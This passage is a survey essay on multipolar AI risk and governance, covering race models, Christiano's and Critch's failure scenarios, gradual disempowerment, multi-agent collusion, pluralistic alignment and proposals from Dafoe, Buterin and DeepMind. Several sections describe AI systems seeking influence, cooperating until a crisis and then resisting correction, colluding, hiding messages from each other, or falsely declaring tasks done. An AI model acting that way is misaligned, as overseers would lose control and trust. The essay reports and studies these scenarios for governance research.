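The danger can begin before anyone has a powerful AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first one. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

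A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The parameter *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When *μ* is large, gaps in capability are usually too wide for a team to close by cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. It also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster if it wins, and it wins with probability 1/*n*, so it loses *ε*/*n*. Teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. Below complete safety, the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*).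 This risk rises with the number of teams because each is less likely to win, and so loses less by lowering its safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set to 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity and number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
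|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 1, five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 0.5, two teams | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| *e* = 0.5, five teams | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In the model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's strength, including their own. A team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, the race is less dangerous if everyone knows every team's strength than if each team knows only its own. Today's AI companies publish test scores with every release, so they are probably closest to the last column.

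Adding teams does not always raise the risk either. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 6, teams that know only their own capability run a 2.1% risk if there are two of them and a 0.5% risk if there are five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams, building trust between them, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, enmity and the number of teams affect the risk only through their product. Five bitter rivals (*e* = 1) could therefore remove the 60% risk in the table by merging into two teams, or by staying separate and reducing their enmity to 0.4.

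The model cannot show that a single project would be safe, because it assumes that any team can achieve complete safety by going slowly. If nobody knows how to align a powerful AI, a careful monopoly could fail too. The model also leaves out what the winner does with its power, except to the extent that the losers' enmity reflects their fear of how the winner will use it.

### Losing control without a takeover

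Other accounts start after the race, when many actors already have powerful AI. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slow failure and a sudden one. The slow failure arises because machine learning is good at goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading a voter or reducing reported crimes. It is much worse at helping the voter find out what is true, or at preventing crimes nobody reports. As AI takes over more decisions, companies would increasingly profit by manipulating customers, and police forces would improve their figures by suppressing complaints.

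Any state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. People would get richer for a while, so there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

The sudden failure comes from AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such systems would behave well during training and for years afterwards, because good behaviour would win them more responsibility. Then a war or a cyberattack might disrupt the world enough for many of them to stop cooperating at once. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano said people could not simply go back. Once they had handed their work to 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other way to get it done, and the workers could stop anyone who tried to undo the change.

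Christiano was describing what happens if intent alignment fails, so his essay is not an argument that alignment is insufficient. He also thought the same problems would arise in a very fast takeoff, but inside one laboratory. A singleton built by the same methods would therefore have these problems itself.

Critch tried to describe a failure that does not depend on any one badly built AI in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story, companies buy software that does the work of managers, and competitors have to follow or lose business. Automated companies can deal with one another faster than with people, and they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that regulators struggle to show any harm. Eventually the web uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need and machines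 do not.

Critch then retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves, and the ending stayed the same. He compared this to a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone may be in front and a person who wanders off will rejoin the others. Stopping one company would do little, because a rival would take over its part. He wanted work on individual AIs to continue, but thought people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

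Christiano objected in the comments that the story seemed to depend on ordinary misalignment. A company whose AI wanted what its shareholders wanted would still automate and grow, but it would spend the proceeds on them and work as hard to secure their food and air as to build factories. Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that small errors compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. He also expected boards to tell their AIs to act without consulting them, because rival boards had already done so. He thought each board would get what it had asked for but would wish that everyone had slowed down.

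Christiano's objection is strong against the ending, because owners of obedient machines would hardly let them use up the oxygen, and errors compound only if nobody corrects them. Critch's reply makes a lesser loss of control plausible. Another commenter pointed out that a company can also faithfully pursue a higher share price and still hurt its shareholders, for instance by ruining a competitor whose shares they also own.

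In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offered a broader explanation of how people could lose influence. They argued that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and labour has earned about 60% of national income for over a century. If machines did most of the work, most people would lose their wages and therefore much of their power as customers.

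Governments would need their citizens less for taxes, as some states that live on oil revenue already do. Norway is a partial counterexample because it remained a democracy after finding oil, but its economy still needed Norwegians to work. Cultures would also lose a safeguard, since an ideology that killed off its followers used to die with them but might survive if AIs could keep spreading it.

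Unlike the AI-enabled coups in the previous section, this could happen without anyone plotting it. Each AI could do what its user asked while the system as a whole drifted away from what people want. Fixing one part of the system can also harm another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would rely on the government's payments when it no longer needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking AI's share of national income and strengthening human control, but said nobody yet had a plausible plan for stopping the process.

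*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. An interruption, such as a war or a chip shortage, would give people longer to react, but it would not restore their influence in places that had already stopped needing them. A voter backlash would be a more serious obstacle to these scenarios. Kulveit and colleagues expected companies to use their growing wealth to shape laws and opinion before any backlash. This is plausible but not certain, because people would still have their votes when the first large job losses came.

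### What groups of AI agents have done

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation with more than forty contributors, divides failures among AI agents by what the agents want. Agents with the same goal may miscoordinate. Agents with partly different goals may come into conflict, which the report defines broadly enough to include overfishing as well as war. Agents may also collude when people want them to compete. Experiments can test parts of these scenarios on a small scale.

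In the report's own experiment on miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. GPT-4 Vision described each road scene to them. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies, even though both models had the goal of letting the ambulance through. The models are old, and a shared rule would solve the problem.

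A user who runs several agents on one task has similar trouble. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a 2025 study of about 1,600 records from seven such systems, which found 14 ways they fail. For example, agents ignored one another's messages or declared a job finished without checking it. Bostrom thought that an organisation staffed by copies with one goal would avoid much of the friction that slows human organisations. These results suggest that a shared goal is not enough, although better models may fix many of the faults.

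As an example of conflict over a shared resource, the report describes GovSim, a 2024 test in which groups of agents fished a lake, grazed animals on a common pasture or shared the right to pollute. Of the 15 language models tested, even the best sustained the resource in only 54% of runs. Most of the models in Borah's experiment managed a shared pool of money better than that, as long as the agents were equals. The rules differed too much for a direct comparison, but poor cooperation is evidently not a fixed trait of language models.

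Military simulations have been less encouraging. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which AI agents ran eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated conflicts in some way, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. Critch's 2021 post imagines a "flash war" between two countries whose warning systems trigger automatic retaliation, so that one malfunction kills everyone. He adds that human operators would not help if they had orders to trust the system. Operators can help if they are free to doubt it, as in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was false and reported it as a malfunction.

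Evidence of collusion comes from real markets as well as laboratories. Many German petrol stations began to use price-setting software in 2017. In areas with two stations, profit margins rose by 28% where both had adopted it and did not change where only one had. The programs did not need instructions to collude. *Colosseum* (2026), an audit of collusion among AI agents, cites experiments in which language models divided markets among themselves or hid messages to one another in ordinary text.

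Collusion would also undermine plans to make AI safer by having one system check another. Agents that run on the same model can cause this problem without communicating. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that they can make the same mistake at the same time, and a human supervisor may mistake this for independent agreement. If the AIs of several rival powers colluded or failed together, the powers would be much less separate than they looked.

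### How far this argues for a singleton

A singleton would end the competition between powers that drives many of these failures. It could spend another year on safety tests, or keep human officials and soldiers who cost more than machines, without a rival overtaking it. Critch imagined factories that build more factories until they cover the Earth. He thought a singleton could build them too, but that competing powers were more likely to, because competition favours whoever produces fastest.

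But although a singleton could keep people in charge, nothing would force it to. Its rulers would save as much money as anyone else by replacing officials with machines, and they would need their citizens as little as an oil-rich monarch does. Kulveit and colleagues' warning about state payments would apply especially to a singleton, because people who depended on a world state would have no other state to turn to.

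Many of these failures call for much less than a singleton. Drivers need a rule about which way to turn. National competition authorities could deal with price-setting software if the law covered collusion that no human had planned. Seyedin and colleagues' game, in which managers could punish players, is evidence for enforcement within a group, but it is little evidence about who should govern the world.

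The strongest case for something like a singleton comes from failures that cross borders. A country that slows down alone falls behind, so a rule against reckless speed has to bind all the leading powers. A few governments could agree on such a rule, and AI might help them look for acceptable terms and monitor compliance. One of Critch's commenters went further and argued that if each power had an AI that served it faithfully, those AIs would see the benefit of cooperating and could work out how. Hammond and colleagues are less confident, because the interests that divide the powers would also lead them to use AI against one another, and conflicts might then spread faster than people could settle them.

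How binding the agreement must be depends on how much powers lose by keeping people in control. Christiano thought the loss was very small even over cosmological time, and that people whose property was truly secure could opt out of the race. Critch thought that ignoring human values would bring a real advantage in the early years, when that advantage could decide who survives. Whether the loss happens once or continues matters as much as its size. A country that gives up 5% of its output once, and then grows as fast as its rivals, remains 5% smaller than it would have been. One that grows more slowly every year keeps falling further behind, as in Bostrom's evolutionary argument. Rival powers could probably accept a one-off loss under an ordinary treaty, but if the loss is slower growth, they would need an agreement that nobody could leave.

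## From one human will to plural values

Rival powers that want a binding agreement on AI need terms they can all accept, even though they will still disagree about much else. CEV relied on finding wishes that people would share after reflection. Other researchers have since asked how people whose values may never converge can live with the same AI systems.

### Fair principles instead of true ones

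The DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel gave an influential early statement of this approach in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, rather than to find the true moral theory and program it in.

Gabriel reached this conclusion by considering simpler goals first. An AI that follows instructions literally can harm the people who give them, as King Midas was harmed by getting exactly what he asked for. An AI that infers people's preferences from their behaviour will learn from choices shaped by addiction, or by poverty that has led people to expect little. An AI could instead aim for what a person would want if rational and informed, which is close to an individual's extrapolated volition. This removes mistakes but not cruelty, because someone can know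 all the facts, reason well about means and still want to hurt people. An AI could also serve people's interests, such as health and security, but stealing may be in a person's interest. Gabriel concluded that AI needs moral principles, so somebody has to choose them.

He gave two reasons for not just looking for the true moral principles. The first is that every major Western moral theory has implications that few people can accept, or leaves too much undecided. The second is that even if someone found the truth, evidence and argument would not persuade everybody, which the philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Building one doctrine into a powerful AI would therefore impose it on people who reject it. The second reason is stronger, since it would still apply if a superintelligence solved moral philosophy.

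Gabriel considered three ways to find fair principles:

- People may already agree on some principles for different reasons. One person supports human rights because life is sacred, and another because rights promote welfare.
- People could ask what they would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thought they would want safe AI and some human control, and might insist that AI benefit the worst-off most.
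- People could combine their actual views, by voting or some other method. Gabriel noted that CEV needs such a method too.

The first has the most evidence, but that evidence is mixed. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found that they converged on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy. Interpretations of the principles differed, however, and few of the guidelines came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America.

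Gabriel's approach is less sectarian than a full moral theory, but it isn't neutral. Fairness is also a moral idea, and all three of his methods assume that people are free and equal, which a committed theocrat would deny. The theocrat might find CEV easier to accept. Yudkowsky's imaginary al-Qaeda programmers could agree to it because they expected reflection to prove them right, whereas Gabriel's principles would require them to live permanently alongside people they think are wrong.

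### Three kinds of pluralistic model

A chatbot can be "pluralistic" in very different ways, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the law should let doctors help terminally ill patients die, and in a survey 60% of people say yes, 25% say no and 15% are unsure.

- **Overton pluralism** means giving every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. The model would explain the case from personal autonomy, the case from the sanctity of life and the fear that relatives might put pressure on the sick, and leave the user to decide.
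- **Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a perspective that somebody specifies. Asked to reply as a Catholic theologian, the model would say no and give the Church's reasons. Asked to reply as a liberal who puts autonomy first, it would say yes.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does. Over 100 separate conversations, the model would say yes about 60 times, say no about 25 times and be unsure about 15 times.

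The third kind is useful for simulating a survey but strange in an adviser, because each user would get a randomly chosen answer. It also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. The other two kinds also have problems. An Overton window that is too wide gives baseless claims the same standing as well-supported ones, and a model that speaks for a whole culture may reduce it to a stereotype.

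In each case someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, which perspectives are available or which population counts. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats a claim of pluralism as testable only if it specifies how the model should handle disagreement and whose judgments define success. A model that matches the spread of American opinion may match opinion in Japan poorly.

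Ordinary training seems to reduce the variety of a model's answers. Companies usually adjust a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare its answers and the model is rewarded for the kind they prefer. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to international survey questions, before and after such adjustment, with the answers people had given. Their measure of distance is 0 when two groups give each answer at the same rate. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japanese respondents and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Americans. The Japanese and the Americans were 0.26 apart, so the adjusted model was about twice as far from either group as they were from each other. Nearly all the other models moved in the same direction. These are old and mostly small models, but the explanation applies to models generally. A model first learns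 to produce answers roughly as often as they occur in its training text, and then learns to favour whichever answer the raters like best.

### A patchwork of conventions

In *Societal and technological progress* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues reject the idea behind the search for a single human will, that rational people would come to share one ethics given enough time, information and freedom from bias. They call this idea the Axiom of Rational Convergence and compare it to Euclid's postulate about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace and still have a consistent geometry. They also cite research in which disagreements persisted despite more education, information and time to think. Most of the writers work at Google DeepMind, though they were giving their own opinions.

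Their alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt of many colours. Communities with different values are the patches, and conventions, courts and legislatures are the stitches. People don't have to approve of the rules for this to work. Someone who loses a lawsuit may accept the result because the procedure was legitimate, while others obey out of self-interest, habit or fear of the police.

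An AI in such a society should behave appropriately for its setting. A mildly offensive joke might be fine from a comedy-writing assistant but unacceptable from a technical support assistant. Leibo and colleagues would give AI systems more information about their surroundings, let communities shape the rules for the systems they use, and keep updating those rules in response to feedback. They would also divide authority among users, app developers, platforms and regulators.

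They extend the argument to human extinction. Even if everyone wants to avoid it, any plan to prevent it has to settle who bears the costs and which risks are tolerable, and people will disagree about both. A plan that treats those disagreements as mistakes may never get the cooperation it needs. This is a problem for MIRI's proposed worldwide halt, which depends on governments that assess the danger very differently.

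Leibo and colleagues present CEV as a leading example of faith in convergence, but this is only partly fair. Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely that there is a grand unifying theory" of what people should care about. He wanted the AI to leave options open where extrapolated wishes diverge, and he denied that its conclusions would have any moral authority over people who disagreed.

However, an AI can leave options open only when they are compatible. One example in the quilt essay is a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. The law must either compel him to make it or let him refuse. CEV originally resolved such conflicts by weighing how strongly people felt, a rule Yudkowsky soon demoted. A court can settle such a case without anyone changing their mind, and a later court can reconsider the ruling.

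CEV would also call for little action if people still disagreed about most things after reflection. Yudkowsky expected the most agreement on the most obvious emergencies. The dispute is therefore about how much people would agree after reflection. The studies of persistent disagreement are weak evidence about this, because their subjects had far less knowledge and time than CEV assumes. CEV's supporters have no better evidence, since nobody can run the extrapolation.

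The patchwork view has more trouble with injustice inside a patch. Leibo and colleagues cite the US government's enforcement of school desegregation after *Brown v. Board of Education* as a case of people obeying a law they disliked. The local conventions had been fairly stable but unjust, and a higher authority had to override them for the sake of a principle many white Southerners rejected. Leibo and colleagues accept that some prohibitions, such as those on war crimes, must be widely shared, but they regard these as practical achievements rather than timeless truths. Yudkowsky would derive these rules from a prediction of what people would want, while Leibo and colleagues would have living people negotiate them.

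### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public write principles for an AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the experiment, which built on Anthropic's method of training a model to criticise and compare its own answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution.

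About 1,000 American adults proposed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers used the votes to select statements, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on those principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution. The public put more emphasis on impartial information and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

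Huang and colleagues compared this model with one trained on Anthropic's principles. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, people found them about equally helpful and harmless, and their political leanings were similar. The public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test, which include age, disability and race, but the comparison can't show which principles led to the lower bias. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution.

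*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic alignment but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. The process also left out statements that divided the participants and produced one constitution from the points on which they agreed, much as CEV would, but with ordinary votes in place of extrapolated wishes. The constitution gives little guidance on what an AI should do when people disagree, and the participants all came from one country.

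*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues of 15,000 people, with representative samples from five countries. They found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. Because the models' answers vary so little, the usual training data is also less informative. If a model offers a rater four cautious answers that differ only in wording, we can't learn from the rater's choice whether they wanted a cautious answer. Zhang and colleagues got better results by prompting models to produce deliberately different answers for people to compare.

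Other researchers have tried to build a variety of perspectives into the models themselves. An earlier system combined a general model with smaller models trained for particular communities, and used another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single small model can learn to present several perspectives by itself, which would be cheaper and simpler than combining several models.

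Testing for steerable pluralism is hard because a model can reach the right decision through faulty reasoning. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined whether models follow the decision policies of particular organisations. In one area, models made about equally accurate decisions even though they differed greatly in how well their reasoning matched the policy. A model that only imitates an organisation's past decisions could depart from the organisation's values in a new kind of case.

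### What no method of combining views can do

Some decisions need a single answer, and the mathematics of voting limits how well any method can choose one. Suppose three equal groups must decide whether a public AI service should answer medical questions freely, answer them with warnings or refuse. The first group prefers free answers to warnings, and warnings to refusal. The second prefers warnings, then refusal, then free answers. The third prefers refusal, then free answers, then warnings, because it thinks warnings give false reassurance. Two groups prefer free answers to warnings, two prefer warnings to refusal, and two prefer refusal to free answers, so whichever option the service adopts, a majority prefers another.

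The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. His theorem covers any rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking, whatever those individual rankings are. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options based only on how people rank those two, then one person's preferences always decide the result.

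A rule can escape Arrow's theorem by using the strength of people's preferences as well as their order. Sorensen and colleagues discuss a family of such rules, in which each member of a jury gives an answer a score *u* and the group's score is

(average of *u*^(1−*α*))^(1/(1−*α*))

The number *α* sets how strongly the rule penalizes inequality. At 0 the formula gives the ordinary average. As *α* approaches 1 the result approaches the geometric mean, and as *α* grows without limit it approaches the lowest individual score. Suppose three jurors score answer A at 9, 9 and 1, and answer B at 6, 5 and 5.

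| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (*α* = 0) | 6.3 | 5.3 | A |
| Geometric mean (*α* = 1) | 4.3 | 5.3 | B |
| Lowest score (*α* → ∞) | 1 | 5 | B |

The jurors' opinions are the same in every row, so whoever sets *α* decides whether the third juror's strong objection prevails. The scores must also mean the same thing for each juror. CEV has the same problem, because it must compare the strength of different people's wishes. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can trade values off against one another this way.

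These limits apply equally to parliaments, treaty conferences and a singleton, so they are not an argument for having many powers instead of one. They are a reason to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent AI could find the one fair compromise, because the difficulty is not a lack of intelligence. They are also a reason to avoid collective decisions where people can decide separately. An AI can explain several views of assisted dying without ranking them, but an AI moderating a social network must either remove a post or leave it up.

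### Plural values without plural power

A model could meet all three definitions of pluralism while one company controlled it. The company would decide which views were reasonable, which perspectives users could choose and which population the model matched, and it could change any of these for everyone overnight. Bostrom's good singleton, which would protect a variety of societies inside it, could run on such a model. Conversely, several rival companies could train their models on similar data with similar raters and end up offering much the same opinions, as Zhang and colleagues' results suggest they have.

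Plural values are still worth having under a single owner, because a model that has them treats users' views more fairly than a model with one fixed outlook. But steerability could also make a bad owner more dangerous, since a model that can accurately represent every community's views could tailor the owner's message to each community.

Leibo and colleagues want institutions strong enough to stop any one part of society from dominating the rest, and they treat a power-seeking AI as one case of that general danger. Yet they suggest that many specialised systems could branch off from one general model, whose provider would keep control of the basic safety rules. Communities could then adjust almost everything except those rules, and a provider that ran the model on its own computers could withdraw it altogether. A community with its own copy would be more independent, but it could also remove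 the safety rules, including any against helping to make weapons.

Participants may have little influence after such an exercise, as the public constitution shows. Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights, drawn from the experiment, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, but it did not adopt the public's constitution as a whole. Participants had no means of contesting that choice. Gabriel argued that democratic endorsement can make principles for AI binding as well as justified. In practice, a vote binds a company only if someone outside it can enforce the result.

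## Governing AI through many institutions

A public vote on an AI's principles needs someone outside the company to enforce it, and the usual candidates are courts, regulators and treaty partners. Few people who studied those institutions had written about very advanced AI before the late 2010s. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale who also worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, set out to recruit such researchers to the subject. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) laid out a research agenda, and in the *GovAI Annual Report 2018* he called the field "in its infancy". He said in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, that his new centre had almost a dozen people.

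### What political scientists asked

Dafoe distinguished AI safety, which concerns how people build AI, from AI governance, which concerns the institutions in which they build and use it. He compared governance research to planning a city. Some researchers work out what is technically possible, as engineers work out the strength of steel. Others study how developers, residents and businesses will fight or cooperate, and a third group designs the city that everyone would ideally agree to build.

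Dafoe asked readers to imagine a leading laboratory that expects a big push to give it superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, in fields such as hacking, persuasion or AI research. Yudkowsky had started from a similar situation and asked what goals the winning AI should have. Dafoe asked how the laboratory, its government and its rivals would behave before anyone had won. He also asked how they could avoid a race, which agreements they could verify, and how the leader could reassure others so that they would not act out of fear. People can make progress on these questions without agreeing about ultimate values.

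Dafoe also listed conditions that make cooperation between states more likely, and AI fell short on most of them. States had not agreed on what compliance would mean and had no easy way to check it. A state that cheated might also gain a great deal before anyone could respond. He was more hopeful that states would come to see extinction as a shared danger, and he thought China and the West were on fairly good terms for rivals in an arms race. Relations have since worsened, and four years later the United States began restricting chip exports to China.

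How much governance the world needs depends partly on how much safety costs. Dafoe described views on which making an advanced AI safe adds 1–10%, 10–100%, or more than 100% to the cost of developing it. Many companies would pay 5% to avoid an accident, and ordinary law could deal with most of the others. If safety doubles the cost, a careful developer may lose to a careless one, and Dafoe thought governments might then need "more extreme solutions". People who prefer ordinary institutions therefore often rely on an estimate of how hard the technical problem is, and MIRI's call for a worldwide halt comes from a much more pessimistic one.

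Dafoe did not rule out a central power. He described four kinds of international body, from weakest to strongest. The first would only set safety standards. The second would also rule on violations and authorise sanctions, and the third could enforce its own decisions. The fourth would be outside the great powers' control and have a monopoly on building the most dangerous AI, making it close to a singleton. He wrote that safety "may require concentration of power and authority", but also asked for the least intrusive arrangement that would work. He wanted to protect any such arrangement against capture by borrowing from existing constitutions, which use elections, independent courts, divided powers and federalism. Early writers on Friendly AI had mostly looked for that protection in the AI's own goals.

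### Defence that anyone can use

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected to central control for different reasons. In November 2023 he published "My techno-optimism", an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for most technology but thought superintelligent AI was a special danger. The cryptocurrency news site Unchained quotes his complaint that too many plans to save the world involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

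One proposal was a multinational consortium with the sole right to build advanced AI. According to BlockTempo, Buterin thought it could become a minimal world government, and that people did not trust any specific mechanism for running one. He cited nine Twitter polls as evidence of this distrust. In every poll, most respondents preferred delaying highly advanced AI by a decade to letting one company, government or international body monopolise it, according to Import AI (2023), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark called the polls "extremely unscientific", and they record only the opinions of Buterin's followers. No comparable poll of AI safety researchers is well known, so claims about how their opinion has shifted depend mostly on individual researchers' writing.

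Buterin (2025) calls his alternative *d/acc*, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up technology, especially technology that helps them defend themselves but does little to help them attack. Vaccines, air filters and secure software are examples, because a town or a company can protect itself with them without waiting for a world authority. Good enough defences would address Yudkowsky's deck-of-cards problem without a Sysop.

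This approach depends on the defences arriving in time. Supporters can point out that people used later technology to repair the damage from smog and ozone-destroying chemicals. But those repairs took years, and a misaligned superintelligence might leave no time for them. Strong defences also protect bad rulers from outsiders, which was why Yudkowsky feared the hell polis. Buterin's emphasis on democracy is partly a response to this problem, although no technology can make a government democratic.

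ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025) summarises two proposals from Buterin's second essay that go beyond defence. He would make the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. He also proposed a "soft pause", which would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% through controls built into industrial hardware. A 90% cut cancels about 3.3 doublings, and a 99% cut about 6.6. If AI computing power had been doubling every year, the pause would return it to its level of roughly three to seven years earlier.

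Buterin suggested that several international bodies share control of the switch. Large AI machines would need fresh signatures from them every week, and each signature would cover every machine or none, so the signatories could not disable a rival's computers and keep their own running. This would remove much of the temptation to misuse the switch. It would also give a small group a worldwide veto, so even Buterin's plan keeps one central power for emergencies.

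### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise that makes such a switch seem necessary. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet and expects its effects to unfold over decades. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations slowly change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their buildings around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and other cautious organisations to adopt AI slowly too, which would give everyone time to learn from small failures.

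They also think the idea of superintelligence confuses intelligence with power. People became powerful by using tools and working together, and they will have AI tools as well. Companies can control an AI without perfecting its goals, for example by restricting its access, monitoring its actions and installing fail-safes, as they do with other machinery.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. They argue that the alternative of nonproliferation, which would restrict powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, creates single points of failure because everyone would depend on the same few systems. They would instead put many defences where the harm happens. For example, an AI that writes a marketing email cannot tell whether the sender is a fraudster, but an email provider can check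 the messages it delivers for signs of fraud.

This is a good argument for dealing with fraud, ordinary accidents and job losses through ordinary institutions. It is weaker on the point that worries MIRI, because an AI company can use its own tools in its research immediately, long before hospitals or banks adopt them. Resilience also assumes that society will recover. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can settle the disagreement about superintelligence now, and that resilience is useful whoever is right. A treaty that restricts AI to a few builders would be harmful if they are right, but going without one could be fatal if they are wrong.

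### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) accept that AI may reach general intelligence but question whether it will do so as a single system. Their paper *Distributional AGI Safety* describes a "patchwork AGI", a network of specialised agents that can together do what none of them could do alone. The idea builds on Drexler's account of AI services. For example, one agent plans a financial report, a second finds company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs the calculations. The researchers expect cost to favour such networks, since businesses rarely need the most expensive model for every task. Shared protocols that let agents find and hire one another would also help these networks form.

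Such a system might appear suddenly and unnoticed when someone introduces a better program for dividing work among agents. Tests of individual agents would not reveal it, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

They would govern the agents through the market in which the agents trade. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper by Tomašev and others, distinguishes economies that people design from those that simply emerge, and sealed economies from those with open boundaries. By default, agents would spread through the ordinary economy with no boundary around them. The 2025 proposal would instead put them in a deliberately designed market with a guarded boundary, and set rules such as these:

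- Each agent has an identity that nobody can forge, tied to a legal owner.
- An agent deposits a bond before it takes on a risky task and loses the bond if it behaves maliciously or negligently.
- Agents pay for harm to others. An agent that adds text to a shared database would pay a high fee if 95% of it repeated what was already there, because the repetition makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate.
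- Automatic circuit breakers slow or stop trading when agents suddenly begin to deal with one another much faster or to monopolise resources.

Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates would let careful agents charge more, but they admit that the risks of a complex task are hard to estimate in advance.

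Tomašev and colleagues combine market design with three other layers of protection: safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation, including liability, insurance and taxes on dangerous accumulations of computing power. If each layer independently missed 10% of dangerous events, only 0.01% would get past all four. But if some shared weakness defeated every layer in 1% of cases, the failure rate would be about 1%, a hundred times higher. That could happen if the agents and the programs that check them ran on similar models. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their argument requires the layers' failures to be largely unrelated.

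Tomašev and colleagues suggest that regulating visible transactions between AI agents in a market may be easier than inspecting one opaque mind. This is plausible for agents inside the market, but a company that ran thousands of agents privately on its own computers would escape the rules. Human approval of important actions could also break down if the agents made more requests than people could read. And whoever ran the market could exclude any agent or halt nearly all activity. Tomašev and colleagues list capture of this infrastructure among the problems for regulators to address, so their proposal also faces Dafoe's question of how to keep a necessary authority under control.

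### Bostrom's shareholders

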